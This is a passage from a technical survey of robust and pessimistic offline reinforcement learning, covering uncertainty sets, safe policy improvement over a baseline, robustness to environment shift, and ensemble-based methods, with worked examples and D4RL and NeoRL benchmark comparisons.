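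Whether the chi-squared set is smaller than the total-variation set also depends on the size of the problem. With the constants in the theorems, 4 actions, δ = 5%, γ = 0.9 and a million records, the chi-squared set can extend farther in L1 distance than the total-variation set when there are fewer than about 265 states.

The chi-squared set also weakens the guarantee. The theorem bounds the policy's loss relative to a good policy, but the robust value is no longer a certified lower bound on the policy's return. Wang and Zou say it "(almost)" lower-bounds the true value. This weaker guarantee is enough for choosing a policy, but a hospital that wants a guaranteed minimum return before deployment needs one of the other methods.

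### Improving on the current policy

A high worst-case value does not ensure that a new policy is better than the one already in use. In the previous section's example, success is worth 10, and the current policy takes action A, which succeeded in 500 of 1,000 tries. Action B succeeded in 60% of its tries. With 150 records of B, the robust planner switches to B because B's worst-case value is slightly higher. But the uncertainty set includes a kernel in which A succeeds 56% of the time and B only 44%. Under that kernel, the switch lowers the return from 5.6 to 4.4.

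A common safeguard is to accept a new policy only if its lowest return over the uncertainty set is at least the highest return of the current policy, or baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, argue that this test is too strict because it evaluates the two policies under different kernels. Suppose a shop earns 10 in a good season and nothing in a bad one, and the probability of a good season is between 0.3 and 0.7. The baseline's return is then between 3 and 7, so it would fail the test even against itself. A new ordering rule that adds 1 in either season has a lowest return of 4, so the test rejects it too, although it is always better than the baseline.

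They instead maximise the worst-case improvement over the baseline π_B:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over kernels P in U of ( R(π,P) − R(π_B,P) ).

Both returns use the same kernel, so uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out. In the shop example, the worst-case improvement is 1. Keeping the baseline gives an improvement of zero, so the optimal worst-case improvement is never negative. If U contains the true kernel, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. The chosen policy can also keep the baseline's actions in states with poor records and change them elsewhere, whereas a test of whole policies must accept or reject all changes together.

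The best policy may need to randomise. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible kernels and two ways to change the baseline. One change gains 1 under the first kernel and nothing under the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of ½.

The objective is NP-hard to optimise, even with an (s,a)-rectangular set. The worst-case kernel makes the new policy perform as badly as possible relative to the baseline. If both policies use the same state-action pair, the worst distribution at that pair depends on how often each policy reaches it and what each does afterwards, so the worst-case kernel can no longer be found by minimising separately at each pair.

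The problem becomes easy if the baseline's transitions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same under every kernel in the set, and maximising the improvement means solving an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues approximate the general problem by setting the radius to zero for every action the baseline takes and solving the resulting robust MDP. They justify this by noting that the baseline usually produced the data, so its actions tend to have many records, and that errors in these transitions often affect the baseline and the new policy similarly. In their experiments, the approximation performed significantly better than standard methods when the model was uncertain.

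In the example with A and B, the approximation treats A's success rate as exactly 50%. B then needs about 390 records with a 60% success rate to replace A, compared with 149 for the ordinary robust planner. The exact objective requires about 2,800 because it also allows for A being better than its record. The approximation loses the strict guarantee. It can be risky if the new policy leads to states that the baseline rarely visits, because the planner would treat estimates from the few records of the baseline's action there as exact.

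For the exact solution, the paper bounds the loss relative to the optimal policy by either the baseline's own loss or a term proportional to the sum of the average radii along the optimal policy's path and the baseline's path, whichever is smaller. The corresponding bound for planning on the empirical model depends on the largest radius at any state-action pair, so one rarely recorded action can make it useless.

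### Changing only well-recorded actions

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, uses a count threshold instead of a worst case. The new policy must take every action with fewer records than the threshold exactly as often as the baseline does (*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, 2025). SPIBB can move the remaining probability to the best action that meets the threshold, which it finds by policy iteration on the empirical model.

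Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C in some state 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and only C has too few records. SPIBB's new policy still takes C 10% of the time, but it can give the other 90% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. A robust policy would often avoid C altogether. SPIBB keeps C because the planner already accepts the baseline's performance, which includes the effect of taking C that often.

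The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(π,P*) ≥ R(π_B,P*) − ζ,

where ζ is a small loss that the planner is willing to tolerate. For a given ζ and δ, a binary search finds the threshold. A smaller ζ requires a higher threshold, which leaves fewer actions that the planner can change. The threshold is also abrupt. An action just below it stays at the baseline's probability however good its record is, while the planner takes the estimate for an action just above it at face value.

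Recent work tries to reduce the data this takes. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* exploits known relations between transition probabilities. For example, if ten state-action pairs share one unknown failure rate and each has 50 records, the planner can estimate that rate from all 500 records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that guaranteeing an improvement under every plausible kernel takes substantial data for each pair, and treats SPIBB as the practical alternative. It combines SPIBB with a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to violate a safety requirement.

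SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital may not know even if it has years of treatment records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses the case where the planner has to estimate the baseline from the same dataset.

*SNPL* (2025) handles several objectives at once, such as raising revenue without lowering customer satisfaction. The algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies and computes lower confidence bounds on their changes from the baseline. Choosing and testing policies on the same records would normally bring back the optimizer's curse, so the algorithm adds random noise to the bounds and to the threshold when it shortens the list. The noise limits how much the selection depends on chance features of the data, and the algorithm then corrects the final bounds for the dependence that remains. Among the candidates whose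 corrected bounds are all above zero, it picks the one with the highest estimated value for the main goal. If there are none, it returns the baseline.

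## When the deployed environment differs from the recorded one

The methods in the previous section give guarantees for the environment that produced the records, but sometimes the user needs a guarantee for a different environment. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a treatment policy for hospital A when all the records come from hospital B.

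In this case, the user fixes a radius ρ to allow for change and uses the data only to locate the centre of the set. The ideal set contains every kernel within ρ of P*, the kernel that produced the records, and the user wants the policy with the highest robust value over this set. Since P* is unknown, the user centres a set of the same radius on the empirical model P̂.

### What more data can remove

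Suppose a machine earns 1 in each period that begins with it running, and nothing after it breaks. In the records, a running machine is still running the next period 90% of the time, and the user wants protection against a drop in that rate of up to five percentage points. With γ = 0.9, the machine is worth 5.26 at a rate of 90% and 4.26 at 85%. The table adds a 95% allowance for estimation error, assuming that the observed rate stays at 90%.

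| Records | Allowance for estimation error | Margin for change | Worst rate | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.05 | 71.4% | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 80.7% | 3.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.05 | 83.6% | 4.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 84.9% | 4.23 |

The guaranteed value approaches 4.26 and never reaches 5.26. If the environment has not changed, the machine still earns 5.26, so in this example the margin affects only the forecast. With several actions to choose from, the margin can also change the policy and lower the actual return.

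Yang and colleagues show that, for an (s,a)-rectangular set with L1 radius ρ and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's robust value is at most γρ/(1 − γ)² below its value under the central kernel. In the example, the drop of five percentage points is an L1 distance of 0.1, which gives a bound of 9, while the actual difference is 1.01.

### Why the margin does not cover estimation error

A fixed margin does not remove the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example, ten actions each succeed half the time and have five records. A total-variation margin of 0.1 lowers every estimate by the same amount, so the planner still picks the action with the luckiest record. On average, it forecasts a worst-case success rate of about 73%, when the true worst case is 40%. It passes over the well-recorded eleventh action, which succeeds 70% of the time, as often as it would without the margin.

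The planner therefore needs a second correction that depends on the number of records. The lower-confidence-bound penalty used in ordinary offline reinforcement learning may be too small, because an error in the centre of the uncertainty set can affect the worst case much more than it affects an average.

Suppose a treatment causes a complication in 1% of cases, and the user chooses a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1. In an uncertainty set centered on the true rate, the worst complication rate would be 8%. With one complication in 50 records, the observed rate is 2% and the worst rate is 10.9%. With no recorded complications, the worst rate is zero, because this divergence excludes unrecorded outcomes. One record thus changes the observed rate by two percentage points and the worst rate by almost eleven.

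### The DRVI-LCB algorithm

Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, combine a fixed Kullback–Leibler set with a penalty designed for it. Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, is robust value iteration with a lower confidence bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, each pass of the discounted version computes the value of every recorded pair in three steps:

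1. Find the lowest expected next value over all distributions within ρ of the observed frequencies p̂. This equals the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of −λ · ln( Σ p̂(s′)e^(−V(s′)/λ) ) − λρ, so the computer only has to search over one number.
2. Multiply the result by γ and add the reward.
3. Subtract a penalty b(s,a), and replace a negative result with zero.

The rest of the algorithm is ordinary robust value iteration, starting from a value of zero in every state.

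Apart from small terms, the penalty is

b(s,a) = (c / (ρ(1 − γ))) · √( L / (p̂_min(s,a) · n(s,a)) ),

with a cap at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. Here c is a constant that the theory requires to be large enough but does not specify, L is a logarithmic factor, and p̂_min(s,a) is the smallest positive frequency observed at the pair. An action with no records gets the full cap, which reduces its value to zero.

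The product p̂_min(s,a) · n(s,a) is the number of times the rarest recorded next state occurred. A pair with 10,000 records therefore gets the same penalty as a pair with a single record if one of its next states was recorded only once. This is very cautious, but the complication example shows why rare outcomes matter so much with this divergence.

The proof requires counts that do not depend on the recorded outcomes. When the data consist of whole episodes, Shi and Chi split the dataset in half and use the counts in one half to decide how many transitions to draw at random from the other.

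### Coverage after the environment changes

The dataset also has to cover states that the policy would visit after a change. Shi and Chi measure this with a robust version of the concentrability coefficient,

C_rob = max over (s,a) and over P in U of min( d^P(s,a), 1/S ) / μ(s,a),

where U is the set around P*, d^P describes the optimal robust policy's visits under kernel P, and μ describes the records, as before.

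Suppose a machine can be in a normal or an overheated state, with one relevant action in each. Under the recorded kernel, the policy spends 1% of its time in the overheated state, and 1% of the records come from that state, so coverage is perfect under that kernel. But if some kernel in the uncertainty set raises the policy's time in the overheated state to 20%, C_rob is 20%/1% = 20.

DRVI-LCB comes within ε of the best robust value with a number of records of order

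S · C_rob / (P_min · (1 − γ)⁴ρ²ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability along the optimal robust policy. With 100 states, C_rob = 10, P_min = 1%, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 100 billion. The corresponding formula for ordinary offline learning, with the same coefficient, gives one million.

The dataset must also be large enough for the rarest possible transition at any recorded state-action pair to appear several times. If that transition has a probability of 1% and its pair supplies 0.1% of the records, the dataset needs at least on the order of 100,000 records. This requirement addresses unseen complications, but users cannot check it without knowing the rarest transition's probability.

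Shi and Chi prove two lower bounds on the number of samples any method needs. When the radius ρ is at most (1 − γ)/20, the bound is of order S · C_rob / ((1 − γ)³ε²), so a small radius does not make the problem easier than ordinary offline learning. When ρ is between ln(1/P_min) − 6 and ln(1/P_min) − 5, the bound is of order S · C_rob / (P_min · (1 − γ)²ρ²ε²), which is only a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² below what DRVI-LCB needs. At ρ = ln(1/P_min), Nature could put all the probability on the rarest outcome.

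"Near-optimal" therefore applies only to a narrow range of large margins. Both lower bounds also require γ above 0.9998. They do not establish whether the 100-state example needs 100 billion records.

In the experiments, a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 0 or 50, or until 100 bets have passed. The recorded coin lands heads 60% of the time. With 100 records per state-action pair and time step and an uncertainty-set radius of 0.1, DRVI-LCB did better from every starting balance than the same method without the penalty. In a separate test, Shi and Chi changed the coin after training. The ordinary optimal policy won more often than the robust policies when the probability of heads stayed close to 60%, but did much worse when it fell below about 50%.

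### Double pessimism

DRVI-LCB needs a count for every state-action pair and a penalty derived for one particular divergence. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the penalty with a second worst case:

maximise over policies π: min over P in the confidence region, min over P′ within ρ of P, of R(π,P′).

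The outer minimum allows for error in the estimated centre, and the inner one for change after the recording. With total variation and a confidence ball, nesting the minima is equivalent to adding the two radii. This equivalence fails for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where nesting also allows outcomes absent from the records to have positive probability. If none of 50 records contains a complication, the 95% upper confidence limit for the complication rate is 5.8%. A Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1 around that limit includes rates up to 19%, whereas a ball of the same radius around the observed frequency includes only zero.

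Blanchet and colleagues build the confidence region by fitting a transition kernel by maximum likelihood, then including every kernel whose squared L1 distance from the fitted one, averaged over the records, is below a threshold. A state-action pair with few records contributes little to this average, so its distribution can lie far from the estimate. This makes the method cautious about rare actions without a separate count for each, so it can also handle infinitely many states. But the average links different pairs, so the region is not rectangular and ordinary robust value iteration does not solve the problem exactly.

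For total variation and finitely many states, the bound on the policy's loss is of order H²√(C · S²A/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode and K is the number of episodes. The coefficient C is the average squared ratio of visits to records over the dataset, at the time step and kernel in the set where that average is largest. For the visit shares in the overheated-machine example, the average is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01 ≈ 4.6, while the largest ratio is 20.

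Robust coverage is weaker than requiring records of every action, but it can still be hard to satisfy. A total-variation set with a positive radius includes kernels that lead to any state on the planner's list. The dataset must then record the robust policy's action in all of those states, including those the policy would never reach in the recorded environment. A Kullback–Leibler set around P* avoids this requirement because it adds no new transitions, but it doesn't protect against a change that makes a new transition possible.

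### Why one proof discards records

Yang and colleagues assume that every state-action pair has a positive probability of appearing in the dataset. For s-rectangular sets, they also cut every pair's sample to the size of the smallest one. With 400 pairs, a million records and a smallest sample of 50, this keeps 20,000 records, or 2%.

With an s-rectangular set, the actions in a state share one budget for change, so the worst case depends on their estimates jointly. If every action has n records, the proof can combine the first record of each action into one sum, the second record of each into another, and so on. This gives n independent sums, and a standard inequality limits the error of their average. But if one action has 50 records and another has 5,000, most records can't be matched this way. Bounding each action's error separately would multiply the total error bound by the number of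 actions in the simplest case, and nonlinear formulas are harder still. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the proof handles each action alone and can use all of its records.

The truncation makes the theorem easier to prove, but there is no evidence that it improves the policy. It weakens the stated bound only slightly, since that bound depends on the rarest pair anyway. The s-rectangular bounds still require more data than the (s,a)-rectangular ones, by a factor of A for the L1 and Kullback–Leibler sets and A² for the chi-squared set. These are upper bounds, so the extra data may not be necessary.

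### Does a larger margin need more data?

Many of the upper bounds grow without limit as the margin goes to zero. This cannot be right, because with no margin the problem is ordinary offline learning. Yang and colleagues trace this to their proof technique, in which the range of an auxiliary variable becomes infinite. For a small margin, adding the margin's effect to the ordinary estimation error instead gives a finite total.

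A larger margin can make estimation easier. In the first machine example, an error of one percentage point in the running rate changes the value by about 0.25 at a rate of 90%, but by 0.16 at the worst-case rate of 85%. Yang and colleagues' lower bounds for L1 and chi-squared sets also fall once the radius exceeds 1 − γ.

The effect of the uncertainty set's radius, ρ, depends on the distance used to define the set. In 2025, Liu and Xu applied double pessimism to the mixture model described earlier. Their bounds do not depend on ρ for total variation, fall as 1/ρ for Kullback–Leibler, and contain a term that rises with √ρ for chi-squared.

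### Choosing the margin

Shi and Chi take the radius as given and say that choosing it from data would need a different framework. Liu and Xu also specify it in advance. A user therefore has to judge which changes are plausible, and should express that judgement in probabilities before converting it into a radius. For the gambler's coin with a 60% chance of heads, a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 allows that chance to fall to 53%, a radius of 0.1 to 38%, and a radius of 0.2 to 29%. A user who considers anything below 50% implausible would choose a radius of about 0.02.

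The same radius can allow very different changes at different state-action pairs. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.02 and a total-variation radius of 0.1 both let the coin's probability fall from 60% to 50%, but the first lets a complication rate of 1% rise to 3.6%, while the second lets it rise to 11%. In Liu and Xu's model the radius applies to the mixture weights, where a suitable size may be easier to judge. For instance, if half the recorded patients are of one type, a doctor may have a reasonable idea of how much that share varies between hospitals.

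Records from several hospitals or years can help set the margin, but the distance between two sets of observed frequencies includes sampling noise. Suppose two hospitals have identical transition kernels, and each has 1,000 records of a state-action pair with 100 equally likely next states. The L1 distance between their observed frequencies would still average about 0.36. A user who took this distance as the margin would be protecting against a difference between the hospitals that doesn't exist.

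A single radius does not suit both estimation error and change in the environment, because only the estimation error shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose a user sets the radius to 0.15 for an action with 1,000 records, allowing 0.05 for estimation error and 0.1 for change. If the radius then shrinks as 1/√n, it is only 0.015 at 100,000 records, far too small for the expected change. If it stays at 0.15, it still includes 0.05 for an estimation error that has almost disappeared. The same radius would be much too small for an action with five records, where the estimation error alone could be about 0.6.

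Testing different radii on held-out records does not solve this, because those records come from the same environment as the rest. The test favors a radius that suits the estimation error and does not measure protection against change. It is more useful to compute a policy for each of several margins and compare the policies' returns under the recorded kernel and under specific changes the user considers plausible, as Shi and Chi did with the coin.

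## Uncertainty sets for neural models, and the case for averaging

A count n(s,a) is useful only if the same state-action pair appears in the records many times. A robot's state consists of joint angles and speeds measured to many decimal places, so almost no state occurs twice. Almost every recorded pair then has a count of 1, which makes the L1 radius larger than 2, and the uncertainty set excludes nothing. Rounding the measurements helps little. Ten measurements rounded to ten levels each give 10¹⁰ possible states, and a million records cover at most 0.01% of them.

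Planners therefore fit a model that generalises from recorded states to similar ones, usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a distribution over next states. The uncertainty set must then allow for the network's errors, including those at states and actions far from any recorded ones.

### Models that fit nearly as well as the best one

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class M of candidate kernels, such as all those that a given network can represent. Their uncertainty set contains the candidates that fit the records almost as well as the best one:

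U = { P in M : average of ln P(s′ | s,a) over the records ≥ the highest such average in M − ζ }.

If M is a finite list of |M| kernels that includes the true kernel P*, setting ζ = ln(|M|/δ)/n for n records puts P* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. For any other kernel P in M, the ratio of the recorded transitions' probability under P to their probability under P* averages at most 1 over repeated datasets. The ratio therefore exceeds |M|/δ with probability at most δ/|M|. By the union bound, the probability that it does so for at least one P is at most δ. With a million kernels and δ = 5%, the set keeps every kernel under which the records are at least one twenty-millionth as probable as under the best-fitting kernel. Uehara and Sun use a ζ of this form, up to constants, and replace |M| with a measure of the class's richness when M is infinite.

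With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's loss relative to any comparison policy π is at most of order

√( C · ln(|M|/δ) / n ) / (1 − γ)².

Here C compares prediction errors instead of visits. It is the largest value, over kernels in M, of the average squared total-variation error along π's path divided by the same average over the data distribution. Suppose a vehicle's speed changes by θ times the throttle setting, plus normally distributed noise, and only θ is unknown. The throttle is 1 in every record, but π sets it to 2. The usual concentrability coefficient is infinite, because no record contains π's action. But an error in θ shifts the predicted speed only twice as far at throttle 2 as at throttle 1, so the squared total-variation error is at most four times as large and C is at most 4.

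As in the tabular case, the lower bound holds for every policy, and the data need to cover only one good policy. But these guarantees now assume that M contains P*. In a table this is automatic, because M can include every kernel on the listed states. With a network it may be false, and collecting more records won't change that. If the vehicle responds differently above a throttle setting of 1 and no model in M captures the change, the set shrinks around a wrong kernel as records are added.

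Generality also requires more data. Applied to a table, Uehara and Sun's bound needs SA/(1 − γ) times as many records as the minimax rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, this is a factor of 4,000. The set is not rectangular, for the same reason that Blanchet and colleagues' confidence region is not. The theorem gives the number of records needed but no efficient way to find the policy, so practical methods replace the set with something that takes less computation.

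### The worst member of an ensemble

A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where records are plentiful and differ where the networks have to extrapolate, so the spread of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use an ensemble as the uncertainty set. Their method, RRPI, repeats three steps:

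1. For each state-action pair in a batch of recorded and simulated transitions, compute the expected next value under every network and keep the lowest.
2. Train a value network to match the reward plus γ times this lowest value.
3. Shift the policy towards actions with higher values, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with exact computation, no round lowers the robust value and the policies converge to an optimal robust policy. The proofs take the set as given and do not establish that the ensemble contains the true kernel, which a finite list of networks almost certainly excludes. As explained earlier, the bound can still be valid if, at every pair the policy uses, at least one network gives an expected next value no higher than the true one. The training does not ensure this, because the networks share their records and architecture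 and can all make the same mistake.

The evidence for such methods comes mostly from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Its datasets come from random, half-trained ("medium") and expert policies, and from mixtures of these. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

Over 18 D4RL datasets, RRPI averaged 89.1. The closest baseline, a less pessimistic 2022 method called PMDB, averaged 88.2. The whole lead comes from one walker dataset, where RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9. On the other 17, the two averages are practically equal. Better evidence for using the worst case comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues replaced the worst network with a randomly chosen one. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, typically by about 10%, and by 72% for the hopper with random data.

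### Training the model against the policy

RAMBO, which Rigter and coauthors published in 2022, trains a model to be harmful instead of picking the worst from a list. As Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, describe it, the policy maximises and the model minimises

λ · R(π,P) − average of ln P(s′ | s,a) over the records.

The second term keeps the model close to the data, and λ sets the weight on lowering the policy's return. This objective imitates a constrained problem in which the algorithm would adjust λ until the model's misfit just reached the permitted limit. RAMBO instead uses a λ chosen by hand for each task.

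Qiao and colleagues noticed that the original value of λ was only 0.0003 and tested others. On half-cheetah data from medium and expert policies, setting λ to 0, 0.0003 or 0.005 gave similar value estimates, so the adversarial term had almost no effect. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates diverged to very large negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded and training collapsed. This left little room to adjust the level of caution by changing λ.

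They attribute the problem to the model's predictions at state-action pairs missing from the data. The misfit term restrains the model only at recorded pairs, while the gradient pushes its predictions towards regions where the estimated value drops sharply. In a tabular model, the worst case at an unrecorded pair is never below the lowest value of any state, but a value network can output any number for an implausible state.

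ROMI sets a target value for each recorded transition, which is the lowest value among states sampled within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. The model should predict next states with about that value. But a model trained only on this target could predict a state that has the right value but that the robot could never reach. ROMI therefore fits the model to the recorded transitions and uses the target only to decide how much weight each transition gets. In tests on two datasets, this weighting reduced prediction errors over multi-step simulations and raised scores.

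ROMI's target can differ from the worst case over kernels within a Wasserstein distance of ξ, although Qiao and colleagues present the two as exactly equal. A Wasserstein set also lets Nature move a little probability a long way, so the method protects against small errors everywhere but can miss a rare, large one. Suppose the estimated next state and everything near it are worth 10, and states five or more units away are worth 0. With ξ = 0.5, Nature can move 10% of the probability five units and lower the expected value to 9. ROMI's target stays at 10 because all the states within 0.5 are worth 10.

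Training is far more stable, however. On the half-cheetah data, training did not collapse with values of ξ from 0.01 to 10, and a larger ξ consistently gave lower value estimates. ROMI scored higher than RAMBO on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets and tied on the other. On NeoRL, a benchmark with the same robots but less varied data, it scored higher on all nine datasets. The table gives average scores.

| Comparison | New method | Best baseline | RAMBO |
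|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 18 D4RL datasets | RRPI, 89.1 | PMDB, 88.2 | 68.0 |
| Qiao and colleagues, 12 D4RL datasets | ROMI, 79.5 | Count-MORL, 77.3 | 67.0 |
| Qiao and colleagues, 9 NeoRL datasets | ROMI, 52.5 | CQL, 51.8 | 42.5 |

The rows are not comparable, because they cover different datasets and the baseline scores depend on who ran them. On one hopper dataset, RAMBO scores 77.2 in Qiao and colleagues' table and 99.5 in Lin and colleagues'. ROMI scores 102.0 on that dataset, which is 24.8 points above the first RAMBO score and 2.5 above the second.

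### Sets of action values

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the uncertainty set around the values of actions, without a transition model. They start from SAC-N, which trains N value networks and gives each action the lowest of its N values. This lets the worst case vary independently across actions, much as an (s,a)-rectangular set does.

Suppose one network assigns two actions values of 10 and 4, and another assigns them 4 and 10. SAC-N uses the lower value for each action, so every policy has a value of 4. If the uncertainty set instead contains only the two networks' pairs of values and their weighted averages, choosing each action with equal probability guarantees an expected value of 7. Chenreddy and Delage test this set and also an ellipsoid fitted to the networks' outputs, which accounts for correlations between the errors in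 different actions' values.

The experiments varied how much risk the behaviour policy took, because a cautious policy leaves risky actions out of the data. The table shows average scores on the smallest datasets, where 100 is the score of an optimal or reference policy. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the networks.

| Task | Records | SAC-N | Ellipsoid | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 90 | 93 |
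| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 60 | 5 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 89 |

The ellipsoid did better than SAC-N on all four tasks, but on two of them the behaviour policy did better still. With a hundred times as much data, the ellipsoid's advantage nearly disappeared except in LunarLander, where it scored 104 against SAC-N's 98. A version that replaces the ensemble with a single network that takes a random input performed about as well with less computation.

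These sets have no confidence level either. All the value networks train towards the same target, and Chenreddy and Delage note that without regularisation their outputs can collapse to a single point. The width of the set therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the number of records.

### Earlier algorithms as robust MDPs

Many popular offline methods have no explicit uncertainty set. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show that several of them nevertheless solve a robust MDP or something close to one:

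- **Methods that consider only recorded actions**, such as BCQ and IQL, correspond to a set that fixes the empirical model at every recorded pair. From any other pair, the process moves to a state where Nature can give the lowest possible reward forever.
- **Adversarial methods**, such as RAMBO, correspond to a set that limits the average divergence from the empirical model over the dataset.
- **Penalty methods**, such as MOPO, subtract a measure of the model's uncertainty from the reward. They resemble a soft robust MDP, in which Nature can choose any kernel but pays α times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference kernel. When α is large, this lowers the expected next value by about its variance divided by 2α.

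For methods that use only recorded actions, a single record therefore reduces the radius from its maximum to zero. The set accounts for unrecorded actions but not for estimation error in recorded ones. The match with penalty methods is loose because the variance in the soft problem comes from randomness in the environment and does not shrink as records accumulate. Many penalty methods instead use the spread of an ensemble, which should shrink with more records.

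Ni and colleagues draw up this list to argue against the principle its entries share, planning for the worst plausible kernel. They think this gives up too much average performance and discourages actions that are promising but rare in the data.

### Between the average and the worst case

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) objected earlier, in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, that the robust objective ignores how a policy performs outside the worst case. If two policies both return 3 under the worst kernel, but one returns 4 and the other 9 under most other plausible kernels, the objective rates them equally. They also criticise uncertainty sets fixed before planning, since the set that gives the right level of caution depends on the policy.

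The PMDB method starts from a probability distribution over kernels, in practice an ensemble with equal weights. Whenever the algorithm updates the value of a state-action pair, it draws N kernels, ranks them by the expected next value and uses the k-th lowest. With N = k = 1 this is plain averaging. The estimate becomes more pessimistic as N rises and less so as k rises. If the expected values are roughly normal and N is 10, the estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for k = 1, 1.0 for k = 2 and 0.7 for k = 3.

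PMDB averaged 88.2 on D4RL using N = 10 and k = 2 for every dataset. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 85.2 with settings tuned for each task. The next table gives PMDB's scores on the three medium datasets as Guo and colleagues varied k. Each cell lists the score in the true environment, followed by the score in the pessimistic model.

| k | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
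| 1 | 106.2 / 91.6 | 82.6 / 33.3 | 70.7 / 63.1 |
| 2 | 106.8 / 105.2 | 94.2 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 67.3 |
| 3 | 90.8 / 106.6 | 105.1 / 82.5 | 77.3 / 70.1 |

Less caution helped the walker and the half-cheetah. But for the hopper, raising k from 2 to 3 lowered the true score by 16 points while the forecast rose slightly, so the forecast was no longer a lower bound. Someone with only the dataset would have seen the forecast improve in all three cases.

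### Averaging and adapting

Ni and colleagues maximise the average of R(π,P) over a posterior distribution of kernels, without any pessimism. They allow the policy to depend on everything observed since deployment. As in the earlier example with two possible kernels, a policy with memory can identify its environment and act accordingly.

They illustrate this with two slot-machine arms and 100 plays. In the records, one arm pays out half the time, and there is no data on the other. A planner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the known arm. The Bayesian policy first tries the unknown one. If that arm pays out 20% of the time, ten trial plays lower the expected total from 50 wins to about 47. If it pays out 80% of the time, the policy gains about 30 wins.

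For larger problems, the algorithm NEUBAY approximates the posterior with 100 networks. It draws one network for each simulated run and keeps it until the run ends, so that the policy can learn to recognise differences between the networks. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

Without a penalty, the main danger is that the value network overestimates unfamiliar actions. A simulated run of H steps estimates an action's value as the discounted sum of H simulated rewards plus γ^H times the network's value for the final state. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the network's error at the final state remains in the estimate after 5 steps, but only 8% after 256. Earlier methods mostly used short runs because prediction errors build up. NEUBAY continues a run until the networks' predictions differ by more than they do at any recorded state-action pair, which often takes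 hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the 90th percentile of the differences at recorded pairs, the average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

NEUBAY has no explicit pessimism, but it is still somewhat cautious. Its stopping rule keeps the simulations near the data, and Ni and colleagues describe the share of real records in training as a softened regulariser.

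### Where conservative methods still win

The full comparison covers 33 datasets. All the baselines in this table are conservative.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | VIPO, 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | VIPO, 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic arm) | 6 | 21.1 | MoMo, 28.1 |
| AntMaze (maze navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | LEQ, 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score so far on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but a conservative method had the better overall average on every benchmark. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with medium quality and narrow coverage, where Ni and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may approximate the posterior poorly.

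NEUBAY's clearest failure is on the hopper's medium dataset, where it scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8. But the best penalty size differed between datasets, and on the mazes every penalty tested made the results much worse. Small penalties barely changed the average score over the D4RL robots, while the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4.

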